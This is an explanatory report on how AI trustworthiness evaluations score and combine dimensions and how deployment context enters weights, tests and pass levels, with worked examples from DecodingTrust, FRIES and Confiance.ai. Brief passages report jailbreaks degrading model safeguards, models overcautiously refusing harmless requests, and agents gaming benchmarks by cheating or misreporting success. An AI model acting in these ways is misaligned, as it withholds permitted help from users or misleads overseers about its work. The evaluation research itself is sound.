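# How AI trustworthiness evaluations account for deployment context

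## What trustworthiness evaluations judge and where the setting enters

A trustworthiness evaluation assesses whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system deserves to be relied on. Evaluators score the system on several qualities, commonly accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy and safety, and often combine the scores into one judgement, which an organisation can use when deciding whether to buy or deploy the system. The tests that produce these scores take place outside the setting where particular people will rely on the system for particular work, and evaluators disagree about how much the scoring should account for that setting.

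The setting might matter because the same error rate can carry different risks. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withdrew in January 2023, describes two imagined systems that are each right 90% of the time. One suggests songs to a college student, and the other suggests diagnoses to a doctor in a critical-care unit. On a scale from 1 to 10, the draft rates the risk at 2 for the student and 10 for the doctor. The student hears within seconds that a song is wrong and can easily skip it. A curious listener may even enjoy the novelty, according to *How do we decide whether or not to trust AI systems?*, a Help Net Security news report on the draft. A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, and the doctor may discover the error too late to reverse it.

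The single accuracy figure also doesn't show what kind of error the tool makes. One unwanted song is much like another, but a missed disease and a false alarm have very different consequences. If one patient in ten has a condition, a tool that declares every patient healthy is 90% accurate and finds no cases at all. A doctor may still have good reason to use a 90% accurate tool in critical care if they treat its output as a second opinion and would make more mistakes without it. In both settings, the decision to use a tool depends on more than its accuracy.

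### Trustworthiness and trust

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves to be relied on for a given purpose. Stanton and Jensen trace the word's use in computing to a 2002 email from Bill Gates to Microsoft's employees, which called for systems that customers could always count on to be available and to protect their information. They also quote an engineering dictionary that defines a trustworthy computer system as one whose service people can justifiably rely on.

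Trust is how far people rely on a system, or are willing to. Stanton and Jensen borrow an example from the human-factors researcher B. M. Muir, who observed that some people used automated banking machines and others avoided them, although the machines were the same, so the difference had to lie in the customers. Age, culture, personality and past experience all influence trust, so people may distrust a well-built system or trust a poor one. Stanton and Jensen were mainly interested in trust, and their draft includes a formula for how trustworthy a system seems to a particular user.

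User opinion can still serve as evidence about trustworthiness if evaluators choose the questions carefully. NIST (2025) collected such opinions in a pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), in which volunteers and experts tried chatbots built for everyday tasks. The questionnaire for ordinary users included the statement "I trust the application". NIST's published example scores for validity and reliability omit that item and are based on users' ratings of how helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying the information was, and on trained annotators' judgements.

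People always rely on a system to do a particular thing, so calling it trustworthy without naming the task is like calling a rope long enough without saying what it must reach. The description should also include the user, because users differ in their ability to catch errors as well as in their confidence. A specialist who can spot a diagnostic tool's mistakes may safely rely on it where a trainee could not.

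The definitions in the field's technical standards also leave the purpose to be specified. In the definitions NIST takes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), validation is objective evidence that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". Reliability is the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", and a safe system is one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Someone has to specify the use and the conditions before these qualities can be tested. Robustness is a partial exception. It means maintaining a level of performance across a variety of circumstances, including unanticipated uses, so an evaluator might hope to measure it without choosing one setting in advance.

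### The dimensions

The broad qualities that an evaluation scores are its dimensions, which frameworks also call characteristics, principles or requirements. Two lists recur throughout the field, one American and one European. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) gives seven characteristics in its third section, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out seven requirements from an expert group that advised the Commission. The group turned these into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020, after a trial with outside organisations. The two lists match roughly as follows.

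| NIST characteristic | Closest requirement of the EU expert group |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability; transparency |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
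| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate characteristic | Human agency and oversight |
| No separate characteristic | Societal and environmental well-being |

The American list divides technical performance into more categories than the European one, and NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. The European list includes human oversight and effects on society as separate items, and an evaluator cannot judge either from a system's outputs alone.

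Neither list is final. Stanton and Jensen used nine characteristics in 2021, including "objectivity", which was no longer on NIST's list in 2023. NIST is now revising the 2023 framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The passage on fairness is an obvious candidate for rewriting because it includes concerns for "equality and equity".

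Researchers agree much more on the names of dimensions than on how to measure them. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024), which drew its findings from 63 publications, reports that the other high-level frameworks it examined were either influenced by the seven European requirements or overlapped heavily with them. But among earlier surveys, only those on fairness offered well-developed quantitative criteria, and the 2024 survey found significant barriers to standardising criteria for the whole set. Two evaluators can therefore measure different things and both report the result as a transparency score.

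NIST states that the relationship between its seven trustworthiness characteristics varies with the setting. All seven rarely apply at once, and some matter more than others in any given situation. They also conflict with one another. A developer may have to give up some predictive accuracy to get an interpretable model, or some interpretability to protect privacy. Where data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. Analysts can measure the size of such a trade-off, but in NIST's view its resolution depends on the values at play in the context, and whoever decides should do so openly and be able to justify the choice. The framework supplies no weights or pass marks. It leaves metrics and threshold values to human judgement, so an organisation that adopts it must still do most of the evaluation work.

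### Deployment context, model and system

The definition of context that NIST adopted for ARIA comes from ergonomics. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines context of use as a "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment", where the environment may be technical, physical, social, cultural or organisational. The standard is about usability, which it describes as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product. For example, the same chair can suit one office worker and hurt another. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) applies the definition to AI, along with a clause on how a system and the systems around it depend on each other.

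Dividing deployment context, or the setting, into six parts helps in evaluating AI. The users are the people who operate the system or act on its output. ISO also counts the people who maintain the system as users, and its wider term, stakeholders, also covers people the system affects indirectly, such as a patient whose doctor consults a diagnostic tool. The task is what users do with the system to reach a goal, such as ranking possible diagnoses to get a patient the right treatment. The stakes are what someone could lose if the output is wrong. ISO's definition of context doesn't include this term, but ISO does define harm from use, which covers health, safety, finances and the environment and can fall on any stakeholder.

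Workflow is the order of work around the system, such as whether the doctor forms an opinion before or after seeing the tool's answer. Oversight is a person's power to check, correct or stop the system. ISO's definition would place both within the organisational environment, but they deserve separate mention because a hospital can change either without changing the software. The rest is the surroundings: the equipment, the noise and time pressure of the ward, the language and culture of the people in it, and the laws that apply there.

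Evaluators also need to distinguish the model, which is the trained component, from the system, which is the model together with its interface, safeguards, data and procedures as deployed. The same large language model could be used in both the song recommender and the diagnostic aid. A benchmark result for the model would not cover what the hospital's version might add, such as access to patient records, a filter that blocks advice on drug doses, and a rule that a second doctor confirms every urgent finding.

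The boundary between system and setting is partly a convention. ISO counts the personnel needed to run a system as part of the complete system, so the confirming doctor could be considered part of either the system or the setting. NIST's term "model testing" can also mislead, because in ARIA this stage consists of fixed prompts sent to a complete application, not to a bare model.

### Where context can enter an evaluation

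Evaluators make four decisions on the way to a verdict, and NIST's framework has wording that invites context into each of them.

Evaluators choose which dimensions to score. For a song recommender, they might leave out physical safety but keep privacy, since listening habits reveal a good deal about a person. They could not justify leaving out physical safety for a system used in a hospital.

The tests used in an evaluation depend on where the system will be deployed. NIST asks that accuracy be measured with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. ARIA went further and set separate rules for each of its three tasks. A television guide had to withhold plot spoilers, a meal planner had to respect the user's diet and allergies, and a travel assistant had to avoid stating falsehoods with confidence. All three applications received a score for validity and reliability,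 but NIST warns that comparing the scores is not meaningful because the applications and tasks differ.

Who does the testing also matters. ARIA combined the fixed prompts with red teaming, in which people try to make the application break its rules, and field testing, in which people use it as they ordinarily might. Schwartz and colleagues justified the combination by arguing that existing methods did not estimate real-world failures. The meal planner's risk score, on a scale where 10 is worst, was 6.30 with the fixed prompts, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Some of that spread may come from how the scores were measured rather than from the test conditions, because this task had only eight fixed prompts and the field-testing score, unlike the fixed-prompt score, included users' own ratings. Even so, a reader who saw only one of the three scores would get a different impression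 of the application depending on which one it was.

Evaluators choose the weights, which set how much each dimension contributes to the overall score. Stanton and Jensen's imagined doctor cares most about explainability, safety and accountability, because the doctor must explain the diagnosis to the patient and answer for it. The student cares most about accuracy, reliability and the system's ability to adapt after a rejected song. Leaving a dimension out affects the overall score in the same way as giving it a weight of zero, so choosing weights and choosing dimensions overlap. The choice of tests is harder to undo, because changing the weights can't recover what the tests didn't observe.

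Finally, they choose the pass level. The doctor and the student both rate the importance of accuracy at 9 out of 10, but they need different levels of accuracy before they can reasonably rely on the tool. The 90% figure might therefore be enough for one and not the other.

The main positions in the debate differ over which of these four decisions should depend on the setting. They rest partly on different guesses about whether results from general tests hold up in a particular setting, and whether results tailored to a setting can be reproduced, compared and paid for. Advocates of one general score would fix all four decisions in advance for every use, so that anyone can compare any two systems on the same number. Advocates of reweighting would keep a common set of dimensions and tests but let each use determine how much each dimension counts. Others favour minimum requirements, an approach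 related to the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and would let each use set a level that a dimension must reach regardless of the other scores. Still others would design the measurement from the setting, starting with the people and the work, then deciding what to measure, such as doctors' over-reliance on a diagnostic tool, and only then choosing the tests.

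## How separate scores are combined into one judgement

To reach an overall score, evaluators first collect indicators, which are single measured quantities or ratings, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. They convert the indicators to a common range and merge them into one score per dimension. They then weight each dimension and apply an aggregation rule, the formula or procedure that combines the scores into one judgement. Finally, they reach a verdict, such as a ranking or a decision to buy. Every step involves a choice that can change which system comes first.

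One published set of scores shows how easily this happens. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and six openly released language models on eight dimensions. Steinle (2025) reprinted the results, rounded to one decimal place, in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, which argues for preference sampling, a method that ranks models under many randomly drawn sets of weights. The models date from 2023 and are included here only to show the arithmetic. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

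| Dimension | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | MPT | Vicuna | Falcon | RedPajama | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 80.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 39.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 97.6 | 87.0 | 77.0 | 84.6 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 73.0 | 43.0 |
| Altered text | 51.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 | 46.2 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 46.4 |
| Unfamiliar input | 75.7 | 73.6 | 87.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 | 51.5 | 54.2 | 51.8 |
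| Misleading examples | 55.5 | 81.3 | 77.9 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 34.2 |
| Privacy | 97.4 | 70.1 | 66.1 | 78.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 76.6 | 46.4 |
| Machine ethics | 40.6 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 26.1 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 27.5 | 30.4 |
| Fairness | 100.0 | 77.6 | 63.7 | 100.0 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.6 |
| Mean | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 45.9 |

Three of the dimensions are robustness to text that an attacker has altered, to unfamiliar styles and subjects, and to misleading worked examples in the prompt. Machine ethics is the ability to recognise that an action is wrong. The last row is the plain average of the eight scores above it.

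### From indicators to dimension scores

Some indicators measure failures, so evaluators have to reverse them to make a high score mean a good result. For toxicity, Wang and colleagues used an automatic rating of how abusive a reply is, from 0 to 1. They took the highest rating expected among repeated replies to each prompt, averaged these across prompts, and subtracted the average from 1. Llama-2's score of 80 therefore means its replies were rarely abusive.

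The average covers two conditions. Half of the toxicity tests used ordinary system instructions, which an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. The other half used a jailbreak, which is a set of instructions written to make the model drop its safeguards. Under ordinary instructions, the three leading models did about equally well, with 79 for Llama-2, 78 for GPT-3.5 and 76 for GPT-4. Under the jailbreak, Llama-2 scored 80, while GPT-3.5 fell to about 17 and GPT-4 to about 7.

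A company that writes the system instructions and prevents users from changing them might care mainly about the ordinary condition. If it scored toxicity on that condition alone, GPT-3.5 would have the highest mean over the eight dimensions, at 76.3 against 74.7 for Llama-2. The deployment setting can therefore change the ranking before anyone discusses weights, because it affects which conditions are scored, and readers can't see that choice in the eight dimension scores.

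The fairness scores need similar care. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between demographic groups in how often the model predicted a given outcome, and subtracted it from a perfect score. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap, so it scores 100 even if its predictions are useless. Four of the six open models scored exactly 100. Wang and colleagues warn that a higher fairness score also indicates a weaker ability to predict.

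A dimension's score can itself be a weighted combination of test scores. The privacy score combines three tests: whether a model reveals email addresses from its training data, whether it leaks personal details given earlier in a conversation, and whether it understands which matters are private. Wang and colleagues state weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but their printed scores match a plain average of the three. GPT-4 scored 77.27, 72.89 and 48.18 on the tests, which average to the printed 66.11, whereas the stated weights would give 67.2. The difference is small, and readers can find it only because the paper also prints the component scores.

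Percentages are easy to put on a common range, but for a quantity such as response time, evaluators must decide for themselves how many seconds count as good. *FederatedTrust* (2023) describes a prototype for scoring models trained across many devices without pooling their data. It lists this freedom among its limitations because the scoring functions greatly affect the trust scores.

Some evaluators instead rescale the scores on each dimension so that the worst system in the group gets 0 and the best gets 100. When the eight models are rescaled this way, Llama-2 still has the highest mean, with 71.4 against 67.1 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4's fairness score of 63.7 becomes 0 because it was the lowest in the group, which makes a middling result look like total failure. Adding or removing a system can also change the scores of all the others.

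### Choosing the weights

Weights are shares of the overall score, so they add up to 100%. Steinle compared three fixed sets of weights on the DecodingTrust scores. Llama-2 comes first with equal weights. It also comes first, by more than eight points, when toxicity gets 30% and every other dimension gets 10%. When the three robustness dimensions get 20% each and the others get 8% each, GPT-4 comes first with 71.9, just ahead of GPT-3.5 with 71.8.

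Steinle's printed equal-weight scores are a little too high, at 77.7 for Llama-2, 75.4 for GPT-3.5 and 72.0 for GPT-4. The paper rounds each of the eight weights from 12.5% up to 13%, so they add up to 104%. This raises every score by 4% and doesn't affect the order. Another table in the paper gives Llama-2's average as 71.5, which matches neither the printed score nor the corrected one.

The top-ranked model changes as the weights move between Steinle's sets. If the robustness dimensions share one part of the weight equally and the other five share the rest equally, Llama-2 ranks first as long as robustness gets less than about 49% in total. GPT-3.5 ranks first between 49% and 59%, and GPT-4 above that. Steinle's 60% is barely enough to put GPT-4 first, and an evaluator who chose 55% for the same reasons would have picked GPT-3.5.

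Few people could say whether robustness deserves 55% or 60% of a score. Steinle notes that even experts find it very hard to state such preferences precisely, and *FederatedTrust* reports that users of its adjustable weights struggle to find the best values because raising one dimension lowers another. Researchers have tried more systematic ways to set the weights. *Trustworthiness evaluation of Large language models using multi-criteria decision making* derives them from expert judgements with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria two at a time and their answers are converted into weights.

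In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) tried to make self-assessment less subjective. They arranged the European Union's seven requirements and their components as a network and applied PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. The calculation is mechanical, but someone must first decide what to include in the network and what to link.

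### Aggregation rules and compensation

Aggregation rules differ mainly in how far they let a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. The table shows the results of several rules for the three leading models.

| Rule | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Compensation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 | Full, at a fixed rate |
| Weighted sum, 60% on robustness | 69.7 | 71.8 | 71.9 | Full, at a fixed rate |
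| Geometric mean, equal weights | 71.2 | 71.1 | 67.8 | Partial, and none for a zero |
| Worst dimension | 40.6 | 47.0 | 41.0 | None |
| Minimum of 50 on toxicity | Passes | Fails | Fails | None below the minimum |
| Minimum of 50 on machine ethics | Fails | Passes | Passes | None below the minimum |
| Pareto comparison | Remains | Remains | Remains | None |

The most common rule is the weighted sum. If s₁ to sₙ are the dimension scores and w₁ to wₙ the weights, the overall score is

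S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

With equal weights, the combined score is the ordinary mean, so a point gained on privacy cancels a point lost on machine ethics, whether the loss takes the model from 90 to 89 or from 1 to 0. Llama-2 recognised wrong actions poorly, but its near-perfect scores for fairness, stereotype bias and privacy make up for that.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights it is

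G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

With unequal weights, the evaluator raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Scores now offset each other by percentage changes instead of points, so points lost from a low score are harder to recover. If Llama-2 lost one point from its 40.6 for machine ethics, its privacy score would have to rise by about two and a half points to make up for it. A zero on any dimension makes the whole score zero. Llama-2's scores are more uneven than GPT-3.5's, and its lead shrinks from more than two points under the equal-weight mean to about a tenth of a point.

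The worst-dimension rule ignores everything except the lowest score:

M = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

GPT-3.5 comes first because its lowest score, 47.0 for toxicity, is higher than the lowest score of any other model. The rule ignores a model's higher scores, so it suits an evaluator who expects a system to fail at its weakest point. It also relies heavily on the rescaling, because it compares one model's toxicity score with another's machine ethics score as if 45 meant the same on both. Llama-2's lowest score, for machine ethics, is itself an average. The model answered 72% to 80% of ordinary questions about right and wrong correctly, but it accepted about 95% of immoral actions when the prompt was a jailbreak or made excuses for the action. Without those hostile prompts, machine ethics would no longer be Llama-2's weakest dimension.

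For a minimum requirement, the evaluator sets a level tᵢ for a dimension. The system passes only if

sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every dimension i that has a requirement

Unlike the worst-dimension rule, minimum scores let the evaluator set a different level for each dimension, or none for some. A high score elsewhere can't make up for a score below a minimum, and the evaluator can use any other rule to rank the systems that pass. If the toxicity score must reach 50, only Llama-2 passes out of the eight models. If the machine ethics score must reach 50, Llama-2 fails, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon pass, and GPT-3.5 has the best mean of the three. If both must reach 50, no model passes. A buyer might need to know that none of the candidates is good enough, which a ranking by weighted sum can't show because it always puts some model first.

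Pareto comparison, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, needs no weights. Model A dominates model B if

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every dimension i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one

The evaluator discards every dominated model. Gains on one dimension can't offset losses on another, so a small advantage can keep a poor model from being discarded. Of the eight models, only Alpaca is removed, because Llama-2 beats it on every dimension. RedPajama has the lowest toxicity score in the table and a mean 18 points below Llama-2's, but it remains because it scored three points higher than Llama-2 on handling misleading examples and no other model dominates it. Pareto comparison can remove obviously inferior options, but it seldom identifies a single best one when there are many dimensions.

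All these rules treat the dimensions as separate, although they may overlap or depend on one another. The Choquet integral accounts for this by weighting every group of dimensions as well as each dimension alone. Marichal, in *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Choquet integral*, presents it as an extension of the weighted mean for criteria that interact. For two dimensions, the evaluator takes the lower score and adds the difference between the two scores, multiplied by the higher-scoring dimension's own weight.

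Suppose that an evaluator sees little use in privacy or resistance to misleading examples without the other, and gives each a weight of 0.3 on its own but 1 to the pair. Llama-2 scores 97.4 on privacy and 55.5 on resistance, so its result is the lower score plus 0.3 times the difference, 55.5 + 0.3 × 41.9, or 68.1. GPT-3.5 scores 70.1 and 81.3, which gives 73.5. A plain average would have put Llama-2 ahead, at 76.5 against 75.7. The drawback of this method is that it needs a weight for every possible group of dimensions. Eight dimensions have 255 such groups, and an evaluator who can't decide on eight weights would probably need to simplify the method to set 255.

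### FRIES, a score drawn from quality assurance

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis to decide which possible product failures to deal with first. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how likely it is, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to detect. They then multiply the three ratings and start with the failures that have the highest results. *Benchmarking Trust*, by Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues, adapts this method to machine-learning models and datasets. Its FRIES score covers fairness, robustness, integrity (protection against tampering), explainability and safety (mostly keeping data and models confidential).

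A rater chooses one to three risks per dimension from a prepared list, such as "The model does not generalize to different datasets". The rater then gives each risk three ratings from 0 to 10, for occurrence (O), significance (S) and detection (D). The scale is the reverse of the engineers' one, so a 10 means that the risk cannot occur, would hardly matter or would certainly come to light. The score for one risk is

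R = ∛(O × S × D)

Each dimension score is the average of its risk scores, and the overall score is a weighted sum of the five dimension scores, each weighted 20% unless the rater chooses otherwise. Rutinowski and colleagues added the cube root because raw products cluster at the low end of the scale. With random ratings, 92% of raw products fall at or below 4.5 on the ten-point scale, compared with 45% after taking the cube root.

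The formula takes the geometric mean of the ratings within each risk, then a weighted sum across dimensions. A good fairness score can therefore offset a poor integrity score quite freely, but a low likelihood offsets a very serious consequence less easily. In the worked example, a model whose decisions might reveal sensitive information is rated 6, 3 and 6, so its safety score is the cube root of 108, or 4.76. The other dimensions score between 3.78 and 5.89, and the overall score is 5.06 out of 10.

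The treatment of zeros is less clear. Rutinowski and colleagues write that nobody should trust a model or dataset as a whole if it scores zero on any dimension, and the Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score*, a plain-language account by Rutinowski, says the overall score would then be 0. But the published algorithm sets only the affected dimension to zero and adds up the rest, so with equal weights a model with one such failure could still score 8 out of 10.

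In FRIES, the setting can affect the ratings as well as the weights. A rater would score the risk of an unwanted song high on detection and significance, and the risk of a wrong diagnosis low on both. But this makes the score depend on the rater's judgement. Ten machine-learning researchers tried it on three models and three datasets, and their safety ratings for YOLO, a widely used program for detecting objects in images, covered nearly the whole range. DukeMTMC, a dataset of pedestrians that its creators withdrew over privacy violations, averaged 3.12, although two of the ten gave it a 5. Some participants couldn't tell what separated a 4 from a 5. Rutinowski and colleagues saw clear overlaps between raters overall, but acknowledged that the experiment was small.

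### The multi-criteria method of Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical industries, based its approach on multi-criteria decision aiding, a field concerned with comparing options that have several conflicting merits. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) sets out four steps: evaluators arrange the relevant qualities in a tree, evaluate each one numerically, convert the results to a common scale and aggregate them. The choice of qualities already depends on the setting, including the intended use and the roles of the people involved.

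The method treats the common scale as a matter of preference. An evaluator gives each indicator xᵢ a utility function uᵢ, which converts it into a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1, and then applies an aggregation function F:

u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), u₂(x₂), …, uₙ(xₙ))

The aggregation function F must return 0 when every satisfaction score is 0 and 1 when every score is 1, and it must never decrease when a score increases. The weighted sum, the geometric mean and the worst-dimension rule all meet these conditions, so the conditions don't determine which one to use. Mattioli and colleagues objected that the weighted sum assumes criteria do not interact, and recommended functions such as the Choquet integral. In 2023 they still described the aggregation step as work in progress. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 follow-up by Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, uses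 tropical algebra, a form of arithmetic in which taking the larger or smaller of two numbers replaces addition.

The programme's rules for a challenge on weld inspection, last updated in July 2025, use a weighted mean. According to *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, competitors submit a component that classifies images of welds as sound, defective or unknown. Predictive performance has a weight of 0.30, robustness 0.25, the detection of unusable images 0.20 and the handling of uncertainty 0.15. Generalisation to new types of weld and the handling of gradual changes in the images have weights of only 0.05 each, so a component that scored zero on both could still reach 90 out of 100.

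Much of the weld protocol's adaptation to its setting happens before those weights are applied. Its error table sets a penalty of 3,000 points for calling a defective weld sound and 30 for calling a sound weld defective. The robustness tests rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and vary blur and brightness only as far as the weld remains visible. These limits come from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, a 2024 review for the same programme, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues argued that evaluators can assess trustworthiness only once they have clearly defined this domain, and that many AI prototypes have only a vague one.

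The protocol also rescales the dimension scores to make the common scale easier to interpret. It uses three straight-line segments, set so that a useless component that always answers "unknown" gets about 10 and a good one with an error rate of about 3% gets about 90 on most dimensions. If the raw scores for these two components were 0.5 and 0.9, the rise from one to the other would be worth 80 points, while the whole range below 0.5 would be worth only 10. The reference points therefore determine how much an improvement counts, much as a weight does.

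### From score to verdict

An evaluator can report the dimension scores side by side, as a profile, instead of combining them into an overall score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It checks whether a benchmark score can be reproduced from the saved output, whether the agent earned it by doing the work, whether the agent's claim of success matches the outcome, and whether the score holds when the agent runs again. It reports these findings beside the benchmark score, which it leaves unchanged. Reporting them separately preserves information that an average would hide, such as that the agent got a high score by cheating.

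A buyer who has a profile of separate scores still has to choose a system. Steinle argues that informal comparison becomes extremely difficult beyond three or four conflicting dimensions, and that people who compare systems this way often leave their weights unstated. An overall score at least lets people challenge the weights. But ranking first doesn't show that a system is good enough to use, and a lead of a tenth of a point, such as GPT-4's over GPT-3.5, is a poor reason to choose one system over another.

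Any rule for combining scores into a verdict reflects a judgement about what matters. Equal weighting leaves that judgement to whoever drew up the list of dimensions, because a topic split into more dimensions counts for more. DecodingTrust has three dimensions for robustness and one for privacy, so equal weights give robustness 37.5% of the overall score and privacy 12.5%. Merging the three robustness scores into one and weighting the resulting six dimensions equally would increase Llama-2's lead over GPT-3.5 from 2.3 points to 6.3. Keeping the three separate but dropping fairness would put GPT-3.5 ahead by 71.7 to 71.1.

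## The case for one general score for every use

A hospital, a bank and an airline may all be choosing among the same few AI systems, and perhaps none has the staff to test them all. A general evaluation, with every design choice fixed in advance, gives all three the same results to start from. The best-known trustworthiness benchmarks largely work this way, though few researchers argue that buyers should look at nothing else.

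One argument for a general score is that some faults cause trouble in almost any job. Most buyers would want to know that a system leaks personal data, or that its answer changes when someone rewords the question. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. They found that the same four concerns recurred: whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbance, fails in foreseeable ways and does limited harm when it fails. But the required level differs between industries. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, which is far stricter than a song recommender needs. The survey therefore supports common dimensions more than a common pass mark.

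A general score also saves buyers the cost of repeating the same tests. Wang and colleagues used about 536,000 prompts to test one model on DecodingTrust. They put the cost of generating the answers at about $9,000 for GPT-4 and $517 for GPT-3.5, at 2023 prices. If a thousand buyers each repeated the GPT-4 test, they would spend about $9 million in total, when they could all have used one published result. These figures exclude the work of writing the prompts and checking the scoring, which would be the hardest part for a small buyer.

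Fixed weights also make it harder to flatter a product. On the DecodingTrust scores, a salesperson could put any of three models first just by changing the weight given to robustness. Nobody can do this if the weights are published before the results come in. Rabanser's team took a similar precaution against their own bias. They suspected that reliability was improving slowly, so they chose their metrics before running any experiments, according to *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the study by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan. One weakness of a fixed test is that developers know what to train for.

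### How TrustLLM and DecodingTrust are built

Both frameworks group datasets of prompts into narrow tests, then combine the tests into broader dimensions. To score stereotype bias in DecodingTrust, for example, Wang and colleagues wrote statements applying 16 stereotypes, on topics such as leadership skills and drug addiction, to 24 demographic groups, and asked each model whether it agreed. They did this under ordinary system instructions, under instructions to ignore content policies, and under instructions that also told the model to be biased against a particular group. Each condition had 1,152 prompts, which they ran 25 times. Models that agreed more often scored worse. The other seven dimensions have a similar structure, and DecodingTrust ranks models by their average score across all eight.

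*TrustLLM* (2024), by Lichao Sun and 66 co-authors, is broader, with principles for eight dimensions and tests for six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. The other two, transparency and accountability, depend on what a developer discloses and answers for, so they would be hard to test with prompts alone. According to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review of the field, the six tested dimensions divide into 18 subcategories and use more than 30 datasets. The truthfulness tests, for example, include TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented facts. Evaluators can compare models on a single task or on a whole dimension.

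In TrustLLM's tests of 16 models, proprietary models were generally more trustworthy than openly released ones. Models that did well on some ordinary language tasks also tended to be more trustworthy, although *TrustLDM* (2026) cites a study of open models in which more capable models were not necessarily more trustworthy. The conference version, *Position: TrustLLM* (Huang and colleagues, 2024), adds that some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests. Those models would have scored well on a test that included only harmful requests. Any buyer would want to know about this overcaution, but how much it matters depends on the work. In a hospital, for example, an overcautious model is likely to refuse routine questions about lethal doses.

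These scores are now out of date. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on fixed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023 so that others could reproduce them. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes both frameworks as snapshots in time. The frameworks' designs have outlasted their rankings. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), for example, tests language models on the same six dimensions as TrustLLM.

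*TrustLDM*, published in June 2026, is a benchmark for language diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one word after another. *TrustLDM* argues that these models may have distinct risks that earlier benchmarks were not designed to find. It also objects to fixed sets of questions, because they can leak into training data and let developers manipulate a leaderboard. General benchmarks have thus begun to specialize by type of system, but they still don't distinguish between uses.

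### The agent reliability index

AI agents need their own tests because they take actions as well as produce text. The reliability index from Rabanser's group at Princeton University is the most developed general score for them. Its twelve metrics are grouped into four dimensions and scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the dimension score is formed |
|---|---|---|
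| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money | Mean of outcomes, actions and resources, after averaging the two action metrics |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Brier score alone |
| Robustness | Accuracy retained when tools fail, when data formats change and when instructions are reworded | Mean of the three |
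| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken; mildness of the violations that occur | 1 minus the violation rate times average severity |

For outcome consistency, the evaluator runs each task several times and finds p, the share of runs that succeed. The score for the task is

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because it behaved the same way every time.

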